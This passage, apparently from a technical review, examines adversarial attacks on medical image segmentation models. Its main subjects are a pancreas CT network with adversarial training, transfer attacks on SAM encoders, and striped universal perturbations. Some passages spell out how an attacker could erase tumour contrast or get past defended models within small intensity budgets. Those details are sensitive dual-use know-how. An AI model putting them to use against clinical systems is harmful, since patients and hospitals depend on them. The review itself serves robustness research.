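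This also limits what one can conclude from SAM-Med3D. A large pretrained model may resist perturbations from unrelated networks, yet a model fine-tuned from it could still be vulnerable to attacks by anyone who has the original. Xia and colleagues tested only one medical model, and it had no defence against attacks. They didn't examine whether fine-tuning on attacked images, or changing more of the encoder, would have stopped attacks made using the original model from working on the fine-tuned one.

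More recent work has made the approach stronger and less dependent on data. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for a region of harmful perturbations around each image instead of a single one. They first find an altered image whose features lie far from the original's and close to the average for 40 images from SAM's training set. They then add altered images one at a time as corners of a geometric shape called a simplex, making the shape as large as possible while every weighted mixture of its corners still disturbs the encoder. They build the region from several simplices, starting from copies of the first altered image with its patches rotated and rearranged. The final attack is a random draw from that region.

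The idea is that two related models are more likely to share part of a large harmful region than a single harmful point. Qin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 12.7% over earlier methods across five datasets. Their targets include models whose developers retrained the whole encoder rather than just a small correction to it. Those models segment shadows, camouflaged objects and roads, or follow text prompts. None is medical, so the evidence for CT still comes from the single network that Xia and colleagues attacked.

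## How was adversarial training applied to pancreas segmentation in CT?

The models in the attacks described so far had no defence. Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University attacked a pancreas segmentation model, then trained a defended version on the same scans. Their 2019 book chapter is mostly about segmenting the pancreas faster and more accurately, and it covers the attacks only in its last few pages. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether adversarial training works for pancreas segmentation in CT.

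### A system of two networks

The coarse and fine networks have the same design but train on different blocks. The coarse network's blocks come from anywhere in the scan, so many contain no pancreas and help the network learn what to ignore. The fine network's blocks all come from a box around the expert's outline of the pancreas.

At test time, the coarse network labels the whole scan. The program then cuts out a box around everything labelled as pancreas, adds a margin, and runs the fine network inside the box with more heavily overlapping windows. On the NIH scans, the second stage raised the mean Dice score from 83.18% to 84.59%, and the worst score from 58.44% to 69.62%. The two stages together took 245 seconds per scan. Running the fine network over the whole scan took 382 seconds and gave a slightly lower mean Dice score of 83.96%.

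For the attacks, Li and colleagues used only the coarse network and a larger set of 305 contrast-enhanced scans from Johns Hopkins, with slices half a millimetre apart. They divided the scans into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until every group had been tested once.

### Attacking a whole scan through small blocks

Li and colleagues built one perturbation for the whole scan by averaging the loss gradients of overlapping 64 × 64 × 64 blocks. At the block spacing used in the coarse stage, each voxel of a 300-slice scan lies in six or seven blocks on average. They raised or lowered each voxel's intensity according to the sign of its averaged gradient.

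FGSM changed every voxel by 10.2 HU, the maximum allowed. I-FGSM took five steps of 3.4 HU, although three are enough to reach that limit.

### Training on perturbed blocks

The defended model was trained with the min-max procedure of Mądry and colleagues, using 128 blocks per update. Each block was first perturbed randomly within the budget, then attacked using I-FGSM with the same budget, step size and number of steps as in the test attack. The random start makes this attack equivalent to PGD.

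The perturbed blocks replace the clean ones entirely during training, so the network's accuracy on clean scans comes from learning to label perturbed ones. Li and colleagues did not try the common alternative of training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images.

### Results on 305 scans

The table gives the mean Dice score of the coarse network after each kind of training.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM |
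|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.84% | 42.68% | 2.01% |
| Adversarial | 79.09% | 67.58% | 65.98% |

I-FGSM reduced the standard model's average score to 2%. Li and colleagues show one scan on which the attack caused the model to mark false patches of pancreas across the image. The attack must also have erased most of the correct outline, because a model that still marked the whole pancreas would have to add false tissue with about 97 times the organ's volume to score that low. For a pancreas of 81 mL, that is nearly eight litres.

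The 86-point fall is about twice the average that Malik and colleagues found when they tested PGD on abdominal CT, although the budgets were similar. They averaged over several organs, some much larger than the pancreas and so less sensitive to a given number of errors.

Adversarial training reduced the drop in score under attack from 85.83 points to 13.11, but it also lowered the score on clean scans by 8.75 points. Scores on clean scans also varied more from patient to patient, with the standard deviation rising from 7.27 to 12.10 points. Li and colleagues don't discuss this increase.

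A few complete failures can inflate a standard deviation, and the standard model had at least one. Li and colleagues report that its worst clean scan scored 0.07%. That scan alone accounts for almost half of the variance across all 305. If such failures caused the whole increase in spread, the adversarially trained model would have failed on about six scans. Those failures would explain only a little over one point of the loss in mean Dice. The remaining seven or so points would have to come from slightly worse outlines on the other 299 scans. Li and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained model's lowest score, so the actual number of failures is unknown.

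The single-scan example makes the defence look better than it was on average. On that scan, the standard model's score fell from 89.30% to 48.45% under FGSM and 6.06% under I-FGSM. The adversarially trained model's score fell from 86.41% to 80.32% and 79.56% under the same attacks. Without an attack, it scored about three points lower than the standard model, a third of the average gap. Under I-FGSM it lost 6.85 points, about half its average loss.

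### What nine points mean for an outline

Wrong labels rose from 12.16% to 20.91% of the combined size of the predicted and true regions, an increase of about 70%. *PanTS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 36,390 abdominal CT scans, reports a median pancreas volume of about 81 mL in its training portion. For a pancreas of that size, a model that marks a region of the right total volume would miss about 10 mL of pancreas and wrongly include another 10 mL at a Dice score of 87.84%. Each figure would be about 17 mL at 79.09% and about 27 mL at 65.98%, the score under I-FGSM.

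The extra 7 mL of missed tissue on clean scans is more than twice the 2.9 mL median volume of a pancreatic tumour in the PanTS training scans. The defended model would not necessarily miss tumours, because errors of this kind usually form a thin layer along the edge of the organ. In *Utility of Pancreas Surface Lobularity as a CT Biomarker for Opportunistic Screening*, Mathai, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested a model with a mean Dice score of 79% and found that its outlines lay an average of 1.94 mm from the expert's.

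The review *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Pancreatic Imaging* describes an experiment by Boers and colleagues in which a radiologist outlining the pancreas by hand scored 87% in 15 minutes, and one working with a U-Net scored 86% in 8 minutes. The standard coarse network, though tested on different scans, scored about as well as a radiologist, and the defended network scored about eight points lower.

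Whether the loss matters depends on what the outline is for. Mathai and colleagues measure how irregular the pancreas's surface is, as a possible sign of type 2 diabetes, and warn that incorrect outlines can significantly affect this measurement. They also cite studies in which the pancreas was 7 to 22% smaller in patients with the disease. Dice is a poor guide to errors in volume, because missed and wrongly added tissue can cancel out. At a Dice score of 79.09%, the measured volume could be anywhere from 35% too small to 53% too large. In practice, much of the error seems to cancel out. *Segment Anything Pancreas* (2026) compares five models on MRI scans and reports average volume errors of 7 to 14 mL, or 8 to 18% of an 81 mL pancreas. Even errors of that size could hide the shrinkage associated with diabetes. Li and colleagues report no volumes for either model.

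A hospital would also have to weigh the loss of accuracy on clean scans against the gain on attacked ones. The defended model has a higher mean Dice only if more than about 12% of scans carry an I-FGSM perturbation. That is far above any plausible rate of attack on a hospital, but mean Dice is a crude measure of harm. A radiologist who looked at an outline that scores 2% would see that it was wrong and reject it. The same outline would be more dangerous if nobody checked it, as in the automatic measurement of thousands of stored scans.

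### Did adversarial training cause the whole loss?

Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on clean images to a trade-off that earlier work had found between standard and adversarial training, but the two models also had different training schedules.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per update | 16 | 128 |
| Updates | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocks in total | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
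| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The adversarial schedule had one-eighth as many updates, each with eight times as many blocks and an initial learning rate eight times as high. Both rates then fell along the same curve, so the learning rates of all updates add up to the same total in both schedules. This is a standard way to adapt a schedule to larger batches, which suggests that Li and colleagues meant the two to be equivalent. If so, the change of schedule alone probably did little harm to performance.

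Too little training of the defended model may still explain part of the nine points. Li and colleagues give the standard schedule for the NIH scans but don't say whether they kept it for the 305 Johns Hopkins scans. On a third dataset, of pancreases with cysts, they trained the same network for 300,000 updates because the task was harder. If the standard model for the Johns Hopkins scans was also trained for longer, it saw more data than the defended one. In addition, labelling perturbed blocks is harder than labelling clean ones, yet the defended model got no extra training for it and may have needed more.

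Two more training runs would separate the causes. The first would train a standard model on clean blocks with the adversarial schedule, so any loss of accuracy would be due to the schedule. The second would run the adversarial training three or four times as long to see whether clean accuracy recovered.

Some loss of accuracy on clean scans was probably unavoidable with this attack budget. The attack can change the difference between neighbouring voxels by up to 20.4 HU, which is enough to erase or reverse any fainter edge between two tissues. The pancreas has many such edges, and a model that must give the same answer whatever the attacker does cannot rely on them. It has to use stronger edges, shape and position instead, so it loses information that is useful on a clean scan.

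The same reasoning suggests that the defence would harm the segmentation of pancreatic tumours more. In the training scans of *PanTS*, the pancreas averages 75.6 HU and its tumours 60.8 HU, a difference of 14.8 HU. An attacker with a budget of 10.2 HU, which looks negligible on a screen, could remove that difference completely by brightening the tumour and darkening the pancreas around it. The averages mix scans taken at different times after the contrast injection, and tumours vary widely, so many would still stand out.

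### How demanding was the test?

The attack on the defended model used the same budget, step size and number of steps as the attack in its training. This is a necessary first check, and the result shows that the network learned to withstand the perturbations it was trained on. It doesn't show how the network would perform against an attack with a larger budget or more steps, or against another kind of attack.

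The test attack was in one respect easier to resist than the training attack. In training, I-FGSM fitted each perturbation to a single block. At test time, the attack changed each voxel according to the average gradient from the six or seven blocks that contained it, and a change that misleads the network in one block may help it in another. Following the average gradient also raises the average loss of the separate blocks, whereas the final label depends on their averaged scores. An attack that computed its loss from the averaged scores would target the final segmentation directly and could well do more damage.

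Li and colleagues mention only in a footnote that, to save time, they calculated no perturbations for blocks containing just background. A block that touches the pancreas extends at most 63 voxels beyond it, so the attack could alter the scan only within about 3 to 6 cm of the pancreas in the plane of a slice and about 3 cm along the length of the body. This limit hardly matters for the standard model, because its score was already close to zero, but it matters more for the defended model. An attacker who could alter the whole scan might also make the defended model mislabel parts of the bowel or pelvis as pancreas, which would lower its Dice score below 65.98%.

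The defended model lost only 1.6 points more under I-FGSM than under FGSM, whereas the standard model lost 40.7 points more. Adversarial training may have made the loss change so evenly within the budget that one step finds nearly the worst perturbation, which is the goal of the training. Or the gradient may have become a poor guide to the worst perturbation, so that extra steps in its direction achieve little. The model would then look robust only because the attack was failing.

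Researchers can tell these apart by running many more steps, starting from several random points and keeping the worst result, or using perturbations from another model. If a perturbation made on the undefended network did more damage to the defended network than one made with the defended network's own gradient, that gradient would be misleading. Li and colleagues ran none of these tests. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* adapted attacks to 3D, including one that uses only the model's scores, so a misleading gradient would not weaken it. Li and colleagues' attack also used plain cross-entropy, and weighting the voxels as CosPGD does might have flipped more labels.

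It is also unclear how the complete two-stage system would behave, because Li and colleagues report neither its clean score on the 305 scans nor its score under attack. If the coarse network misses the pancreas, the box may exclude it, and the fine network then can't segment it. If the coarse network instead wrongly marks tissue as pancreas in many places, the box becomes very large, and the fine network has to search most of the abdomen. It might still work, since it scored 83.96% on the clean NIH scans when run over the whole scan, and perturbations designed for one network often transfer badly to another. But these two networks share a design and were trained on the same patients, which makes transfer more likely. An attacker who knew the parameters of both could also attack them together, so a defended system would need adversarial training in both stages.

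### Later work on the pancreas

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. Malik and colleagues reported no separate result for the pancreas and trained no defended models. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* applied a less computationally demanding form of adversarial training to a set of tasks that includes the pancreas. Papers whose titles mention the pancreas and the word "adversarial" more often concern the other, unrelated kind of adversarial training. For example, *Attention‐guided duplex adversarial U‐net for pancreatic segmentation from computed tomography images* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2022) adds two adversarial networks to a U-Net.

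The Johns Hopkins results therefore come from one network design, one hospital and one perturbation budget. Li and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different random starting parameters, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the models was due to chance.

### How the clean scores compare with current models

The standard model was a strong baseline for its time. *Deep Learning for Pancreas Segmentation* (2024), a systematic review, lists another Johns Hopkins network that scored 87.8% on 1,150 scans, almost exactly the same as the standard model. It also lists a Mayo Clinic model that scored 91% on 41 test scans and 89% on the NIH set.

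More recent evaluations report lower scores, mainly because the tests are harder. For *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the inventors of 19 network designs to train them on 5,195 scans from 76 hospitals, then tested the results on 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins, which had contributed no training data. The best pancreas score was 83.4% on the Johns Hopkins scans and 77.3% on 743 scans from Basel, some of which were taken without contrast. Mathai and colleagues compared four publicly described models on 25 scans from the NIH Clinical Center. The best was PancAP, an nnU-Net trained on 1,350 scans, and the others scored between 75% and 78%.

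| Model | Training scans | Test scans | Pancreas Dice (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse network, standard training | about 229 from Johns Hopkins | 305 from Johns Hopkins | 87.8 ± 7.3 |
| Coarse network, adversarial training | about 229 from Johns Hopkins | 305 from Johns Hopkins | 79.1 ± 12.1 |
| Best in *Touchstone* | 5,195 from 76 other hospitals | 5,160 from Johns Hopkins | 83.4 ± 10.7 |
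| Best in *Touchstone* | 5,195 from 76 hospitals | 743 from Basel | 77.3 ± 24.9 |
| PancAP | 1,350 from a public dataset | 25 from the NIH Clinical Center | 79 ± 17 |

The defended model scored 79.1% on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data and would probably score lower elsewhere, so this result does not show that it is as good as PancAP. The fairest comparison in the table is with the best *Touchstone* model on Johns Hopkins scans, which come from the same hospital but different patients. That model was not trained on any Johns Hopkins scans, yet it scored four points higher than the defended model. On this evidence, adversarial training lowered accuracy about twice as much as moving a good current model to an unfamiliar hospital did.

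Mathai and colleagues treat a Dice score above 75% as acceptable, following earlier studies. The defended model averages above 75% on clean scans but nine points below it under I-FGSM. With a standard deviation of 12 points, many individual clean scans must also have scored below 75%.

The pancreas is still hard for newer models to segment. In *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026), no model in the comparison scored above 0.67 on the body of the pancreas (its middle part), while three of the same models scored above 0.90 on the spleen. Part of that gap arises because the border between body and tail is a convention with no visible edge. But scores for the whole pancreas are also well below those for larger organs. In *Touchstone*, the best model scored 96.4% on the liver, 13 points more than the best score on the pancreas. A defence that lowers accuracy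 by nine points therefore does so on an organ where current models have little accuracy to lose.

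## Does the perturbation structure seen on natural images also appear in CT?

Adversarial training may change what a successful attack looks like, as well as how much damage it does. *Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019) compared perturbations calculated against ordinary networks with those calculated against adversarially trained ones. On photographs, the perturbations against ordinary networks looked like fine noise. Those against adversarially trained networks were coarser, and neighbouring pixels tended to change in the same direction. Li, Bai and colleagues called this property regional homogeneity and reported that it also holds for CT, citing the adversarially trained pancreas model. Yingwei Li was the first author of both this paper and the pancreas study.

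If the same structure appears in CT, an attacker would know roughly what kind of perturbation to try against a defended model, even without knowing its parameters. Developers could also use the patchiness of perturbations as a quick check that adversarial training has changed what a network responds to.

### The evidence from CT

The claim about CT rests on one panel of a four-panel figure. Each panel shows a perturbation against an ordinary network above one against an adversarially trained network. Three panels use photographs, each with a different kind of adversarial training, and the fourth uses CT. Li, Bai and colleagues mention the CT panel in part of one sentence. They report no measurements and don't say how many scans they examined or how they chose the example.

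The pancreas study itself adds little. Li and colleagues show perturbations magnified five times but neither measure nor discuss the pattern.

One picture is weak evidence about the structure of a 3D perturbation. A single slice can't show whether voxels change in the same direction as those above and below them. Enlarging part of a slice for print can blend neighbouring pixels, which makes any pattern look smoother. The two pancreas networks also had different training schedules, which could affect the pattern.

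### How to measure patchiness

A 4 × 4 grid of signs, with a plus where the attack raised a pixel's value and a minus where it lowered it, has 24 pairs of neighbouring cells, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. In a checkerboard, no pair has matching signs. If the left half is all plus and the right half all minus, 20 pairs match and the four that straddle the boundary do not.

| Pattern | Horizontal pairs that agree | Vertical pairs that agree | Total | Autocorrelation |
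|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 24 | −1 |
| Random signs, on average | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 24 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes one pixel wide | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 24 | 0 |
| Two half-blocks | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 24 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the spatial autocorrelation, which for these patterns is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Iterative attacks can change voxels by different amounts, so they need a more general formula:

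$$A(d) = \frac{\text{mean of } r_i\, r_{i+d}}{\text{mean of } r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the change at voxel i and $r_{i+d}$ is the change at a voxel d away. In fine noise, A(d) falls to about zero within a voxel or two. In a patchy perturbation, it stays positive over roughly the width of a patch, so plotting A(d) against d also shows the patch size.

The stripes are highly regular, yet their total across directions is the same as the average for random signs, so the value for each direction should be reported separately.

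Another measure is the power spectrum, which shows how much of a perturbation's power lies at each spatial frequency, from broad waves to fine ones. The half-blocks have all their power in a wave with one cycle across the grid, while the checkerboard has all of its power in the finest wave the grid can hold, with two cycles in each direction. If an attack moves every pixel by exactly ε, the total power is the same for every pattern, so the spectra for two networks can differ only in how that power is distributed across frequencies.

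In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) took the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation of a photograph, summed the power at each frequency over all orientations, and divided by the total power. The same procedure would work on CT volumes, preferably with frequencies in cycles per millimetre, because voxel spacing can differ between directions. In the Johns Hopkins scans, the slices are 0.5 mm apart, but voxels within a slice can be nearly 1 mm wide. A patch that is equally wide in all directions could therefore cover nearly twice as many voxels along the body as across it.

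The pancreas attack skipped background blocks, which left large parts of each scan unchanged and could also distort the result. If a perturbation of random signs covered a tenth of a scan, and the measurement counted unchanged neighbours as agreeing, about 95% of neighbouring voxel pairs would agree. The measurement should therefore include only voxels that the attack could change. The attack also averages gradients from overlapping blocks. The set of blocks being averaged changes abruptly at each block's edge, which could leave seams in the perturbation. Measuring perturbations of single blocks as well would show how much the averaging matters.

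With those precautions, the Johns Hopkins data would allow 305 paired comparisons, one per patient, between the ordinary and the defended network. If the claim is right, the defended network's perturbation should have higher autocorrelation than the ordinary network's in nearly every patient.

### How the observation became an attack

Li, Bai and colleagues wanted perturbations that would transfer to defended networks. They reasoned that if patchy perturbations are what harms such networks, an attacker could calculate an ordinary perturbation on an undefended network and make it patchy. They began with FGSM and inserted a small trainable network, the gradient transformer T, before the sign is taken:

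$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(T(g)), \qquad T(g) = RN(conv(g)) + g$$

Here g is the gradient of the undefended network's loss with respect to the image. The convolution, conv, mixes the three colour values at each pixel. RN stands for region norm, which ties together the values within each region of the image. The attacker chooses the regions in advance, and in most of the experiments each column of pixels was one region. For pixel i in region k, the region norm computes

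$$y_i = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k$$

where $x_i$ is the input, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the inputs in that region. Training adjusts $\gamma_k$, which controls how much the pixels in a region may differ, and $\beta_k$, which shifts them all together.

Suppose a column has four pixels with gradient values of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.1. Plain FGSM would raise two of the pixels and lower the other two. The values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, so they normalise to about 0.47, −0.94, 1.41 and −0.94. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the outputs are about 1.24, 0.53, 1.71 and 0.53. All four are positive and remain so when the original gradient is added back, so the attack raises the whole column. The perturbation is uniform across a region whenever the region's shift is large enough to outweigh the differences within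 it.

The attacker trains T using only the undefended network. In each step, the attacker calculates g on that network, transforms it with T, adds the resulting perturbation to the image, and runs the network on the altered image. The attacker then adjusts T to increase the loss, keeping the network fixed. The region norm initially outputs zero, so the first perturbations are the same as those of plain FGSM.

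### Why an under-fitted module gives a universal perturbation

The finished attack uses the same perturbation for every image, although nothing in the training requires this. Li, Bai and colleagues attribute this to under-fitting, which happens when a model has too few parameters to capture the differences between its training examples. The gradient transformer has 12 parameters in the convolution and two for each region, or 612 for an image 300 pixels wide with one region per column. They trained it on 5,000 images. With this few parameters, the module can't produce a suitable pattern for each image and instead learns one that raises the loss for most of them.

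They checked this by comparing the signals inside the trained module. After training on 5,000 or 45,000 images, the region norm's output was much larger than the gradient added to it, and the gradient had little effect on the convolution's output. After training on only four images, the convolution's output still depended on the gradient.

Feeding the trained module zeros instead of a gradient produces a single fixed pattern. The convolution then gives the same value at every pixel of a colour channel, and the region norm turns it into one value per column. An attacker can add the resulting vertical stripes to any image of the right size without seeing the image beforehand. An earlier universal method, which trains a network on random noise, can use the same regions. With that method, the stripes raised one defended network's error rate by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 24.6 for the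 gradient transformer.

### Results on photographs

Li, Bai and colleagues tested the stripes against nine defences on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. At ε = 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the stripes raised the error rate by an average of 21.6 points, which was 14.0 points more than the average for five earlier attacks. The next table gives the results for five of the defences, with perturbations calculated on Inception v3, an undefended network. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes the image at each step to improve transfer.

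| Defence | Clean error (%) | Rise at ε = 16: FGSM / DIM / stripes | Rise at ε = 32: FGSM / DIM / stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising the image first | 18.6 | 2.8 / 11.9 / 26.8 | 20.7 / 32.1 / 57.5 |
| Training on other networks' perturbations | 21.3 | 6.9 / 10.8 / 24.6 | 13.3 / 19.6 / 57.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.6 | 17.0 / 15.5 / 17.8 | 32.3 / 24.7 / 39.4 |
| PGD adversarial training | 40.9 | 1.9 / 1.8 / 2.4 | 12.8 / 7.7 / 25.8 |
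| PGD training with feature denoising | 35.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 / 2.4 | 13.3 / 8.2 / 24.5 |

The stripes do least damage to the two networks with PGD adversarial training, the kind used for the pancreas model. At ε = 16, they raised the error of the plain PGD-trained network by 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 for FGSM, a difference of 25 photographs out of 5,000. When the perturbations were calculated on a different undefended network, DIM raised the error slightly more than the stripes did, by 2.36 points compared with 2.20. The stripes had a clear advantage against this defence only at ε = 32, where they raised the error by 25.8 points, compared with 12.8 for FGSM.

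This result fits poorly with the reasoning behind the attack, because the figure that inspired it shows patchy perturbations against networks trained in these same ways. PGD training itself may explain the result. If perturbations against a robust network are patchy, then much of the network's PGD training uses patchy perturbations. Perturbations made against other, undefended networks are mostly fine noise, so a network trained on those has had little exposure to patches. If this explanation is right, the observation about patchiness could be correct but of little use for attacking PGD-trained networks within the perturbation budget used in their training.

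A control experiment suggests that much of the damage comes from adding any stripes at all. Li, Bai and colleagues gave each column a random sign, without using information from any network, and used these stripes to attack the network trained on other networks' perturbations. Its error rate rose by 14.0 points, more than with FGSM or DIM. Training the stripes raised the increase to 24.6 points, so random stripes alone produced more than half of the effect.

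The shape of the regions also mattered little. Horizontal stripes, diagonal stripes and a grid worked about as well as vertical stripes. But each pattern pushed the network towards particular wrong answers. The grid, for example, often made it classify images as a quilt or a shower curtain. Li, Bai and colleagues suggest that the perturbations disturb the simple texture and shape features that networks compute first.

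In one test, perturbations calculated on a network that segments photographs transferred to a different network that detects objects, although the detector had no defence. They lowered its mean average precision, the usual detection score, from 69.2 to 31.6, while the FGSM attack lowered it to 43.1 and the DIM attack to 36.2.

The natural-image experiments did not include CT, and the perturbation budgets make their results unlikely to carry over directly. On the pancreas study's 340 HU window, budgets of 16 and 32 correspond to about 21 and 43 HU, whereas the pancreas model was trained against changes of up to 10.2 HU. The stripes clearly beat FGSM against PGD training only at the budget of 32, about four times that limit.

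A universal perturbation for CT would also have to work on scans of very different lengths, since the Johns Hopkins scans have between 319 and 1,051 slices. An attacker could repeat the same stripes in every slice, but they would fall at a different position in each overlapping block that the segmentation network processes. A simple first experiment would be to add random stripes of ±10.2 HU to the scans and compare the defended network's Dice score with its score under random noise of the same size. If the stripes lowered the score much more than the noise did, it would be worth training them as a universal perturbation.

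### Why might robust networks produce patches?

One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network's gradient follow features a person can see. An ordinary network may rely on faint texture, so the direction that raises its loss can reverse from one pixel to the next. A robust network depends more on visible edges and shapes, so the attacker must weaken them, for example by darkening a bright organ and brightening the tissue around it. On a CT scan, this would produce organ-shaped patches.

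Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low spatial frequencies, the broad structure of an image. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a study of attacks without access to the model, notes that typical adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies. Training on them would teach a network to ignore fine detail. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes a study in which adversarially trained networks relied more on low frequencies, while standard networks used both low and high ones.

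A shift of this kind would leave a weakness. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma and Ding (2019) attacked the best defences from a 2017 competition with perturbations limited to chosen frequencies. The adversarially trained networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks were. However, these perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of ε = 16, so an attacker would find them harder to hide than fine noise.

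A perturbation can be regionally homogeneous without being low-frequency. Stripes one pixel wide, for example, are uniform along each column but change as quickly as possible from one column to the next. The success of the striped attack therefore does not prove that robust networks are weak against low frequencies in general. *It Is All About Data* describes a study in which successful universal perturbations consisted mainly of high frequencies.

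Shao and colleagues provide the most careful measurements of perturbation structure on photographs. They made networks harder to attack without adversarial training, by training them to classify photographs while matching recordings of human brain activity. In both robust and ordinary networks, perturbation power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the high ones. Perturbations against the robust networks had a larger share of their power at some lower frequencies and a smaller share in the highest band. If perturbations against defended CT networks behave similarly, they would be coarser than those against ordinary networks but still mostly fine-grained.

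The correlation between robustness and the share of power changed sign across frequency bands, so dividing frequencies only into coarse and fine would hide the pattern. Robustness rose with the share of power below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98). It fell with the share between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67) and between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81).

Shao and colleagues then tested whether the shift in frequency causes the robustness. They scrambled the structure outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which forced networks to rely on that band. Networks pushed towards low frequencies became only modestly more robust, even though they shifted towards these frequencies much more than the networks matched to brain activity did. Pushing networks towards the 28–56 band did not help and sometimes made them less robust. Reliance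 on lower frequencies therefore looks more like a by-product of robustness than its main cause. Patchy perturbations in CT might likewise indicate that adversarial training had worked, but training a network to prefer coarse structure would not necessarily make it robust.

The two explanations overlap because organs are large, so an organ-shaped patch has a lot of low-frequency power. But they predict different patch locations. If the gradient follows visible features, the sign of the perturbation should be mostly the same inside the pancreas and tend to flip at its border. If the network merely responds more strongly to low frequencies, patches need not line up with any organ. One could compare the share of voxels that the perturbation raises inside the expert's outline with the share just outside it, then repeat the calculation with another patient's outline as a control.

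### What studies of medical images suggest

Studies of medical classifiers offer some evidence that robust gradients follow visible features. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compares saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. A standard network's map was noisy and matched the lesion poorly. Adversarially trained networks produced maps that followed the lesion more closely as the perturbation budget used in training rose from 0.5 to 4, but noise began to return at a budget of 9. This budget limits the total size of the change to the image, not the largest change to any pixel.

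In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), six experienced radiologists rated saliency maps for X-ray, CT and MRI, and gave significantly better ratings to maps from adversarially trained networks.

These maps are only indirect evidence about perturbations, because a gradient saliency map shows the size of each pixel's gradient but not its sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. If the gradients of four neighbouring pixels are +0.8, −0.8, +0.8 and −0.8, the map shows a uniform patch, but the perturbation alternates from pixel to pixel. Researchers could settle the matter by taking the gradients used to make the maps and measuring how often neighbouring signs agree. The noise at the largest budget suggests that the pattern may depend on the strength of the training attack, but the pancreas study used only one budget.

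Other work suggests caution in applying results from photographs to medical scans. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack on medical classifiers, reports that Ma and colleagues found that attacks need smaller perturbations on medical images than on natural ones. Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks are easy to detect, and attributed this to extensive changes outside the lesion. But sign-based attacks change unimportant pixels as much as important ones, so the changes outside the lesion may partly reflect the method rather than where the network is sensitive. These findings concern classifiers, and they don't show whether adversarial training makes perturbations coarser.

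The frequency analysis by Malik and colleagues is closer to the case of CT segmentation, because it covers 3D networks and two sets of abdominal CT scans. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a perturbation as a sum of waves. They kept only the waves selected by a filter M, converted the result back and added it to the clean scan x:

$$x'_{freq} = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\left(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x' - x)\right)$$

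Here x′ is the attacked scan and IDCT is the inverse transform. On a block 96 voxels wide, the paper's widest low-frequency filter keeps the first 32 waves in each direction. The shortest of these repeats about every six voxels.

Malik and colleagues found that the lowest frequencies caused nearly all the loss of accuracy from VAFA, the frequency-domain attack introduced in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023). Low frequencies also mattered most in the attacks that change voxels directly (FGSM, PGD and CosPGD), but less strongly. On AbdomenCT-1K and the heart MRI scans, the high-frequency part of these perturbations also lowered accuracy noticeably. Malik and colleagues point out that the importance of low frequencies differs from earlier findings on photographs, which linked the loss of accuracy to high frequencies.

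All of these networks were undefended. In *Regional Homogeneity*, the contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on photographs depends on perturbations against the ordinary ones being fine noise. If perturbations against ordinary CT networks already contain a lot of broad structure, adversarial training has less to change, and the contrast could be smaller.

The filter experiment measures how much damage each frequency band of a perturbation does, not how much of the perturbation is in that band, so it can't show whether the structure seen on natural images also appears in CT. The widest low-frequency filter keeps 1 in 27 frequency components. If a perturbation were pure random noise, filtering would leave only about 19% of its amplitude. If so small a remainder did much of the damage, then either the networks are very sensitive to broad changes or the perturbations were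 not like random noise. Power spectra of the same perturbations would show which. Malik and colleagues state that their code and models are publicly available, so researchers could measure the undefended half of the comparison without training new networks.

The most recent evidence from medical segmentation comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, they plot how the balance between frequencies in the networks' internal features changes during standard and adversarial training. They argue that adversarial training pushes a network towards broad structure when the attack targets fine detail, and towards fine detail when the attack targets broad structure. If they are right, adversarial training does not inevitably lead to coarse perturbations, and training a CT network against a low-frequency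 attack might even lead to finer ones.

Lu and colleagues' own defence suggests that robustness doesn't always come with a move to low frequencies. It adds small random noise inside the network during training. On CT images of lung nodules, more noise made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The noise also moved the energy of the network's features towards the finest diagonal detail, and Lu and colleagues added a separate filter to remove that detail. Features inside a network are not the same as perturbations of its input, so this doesn't directly contradict regional homogeneity, but it is a reason to measure the perturbations themselves before assuming that a robust CT network must produce coarse ones.

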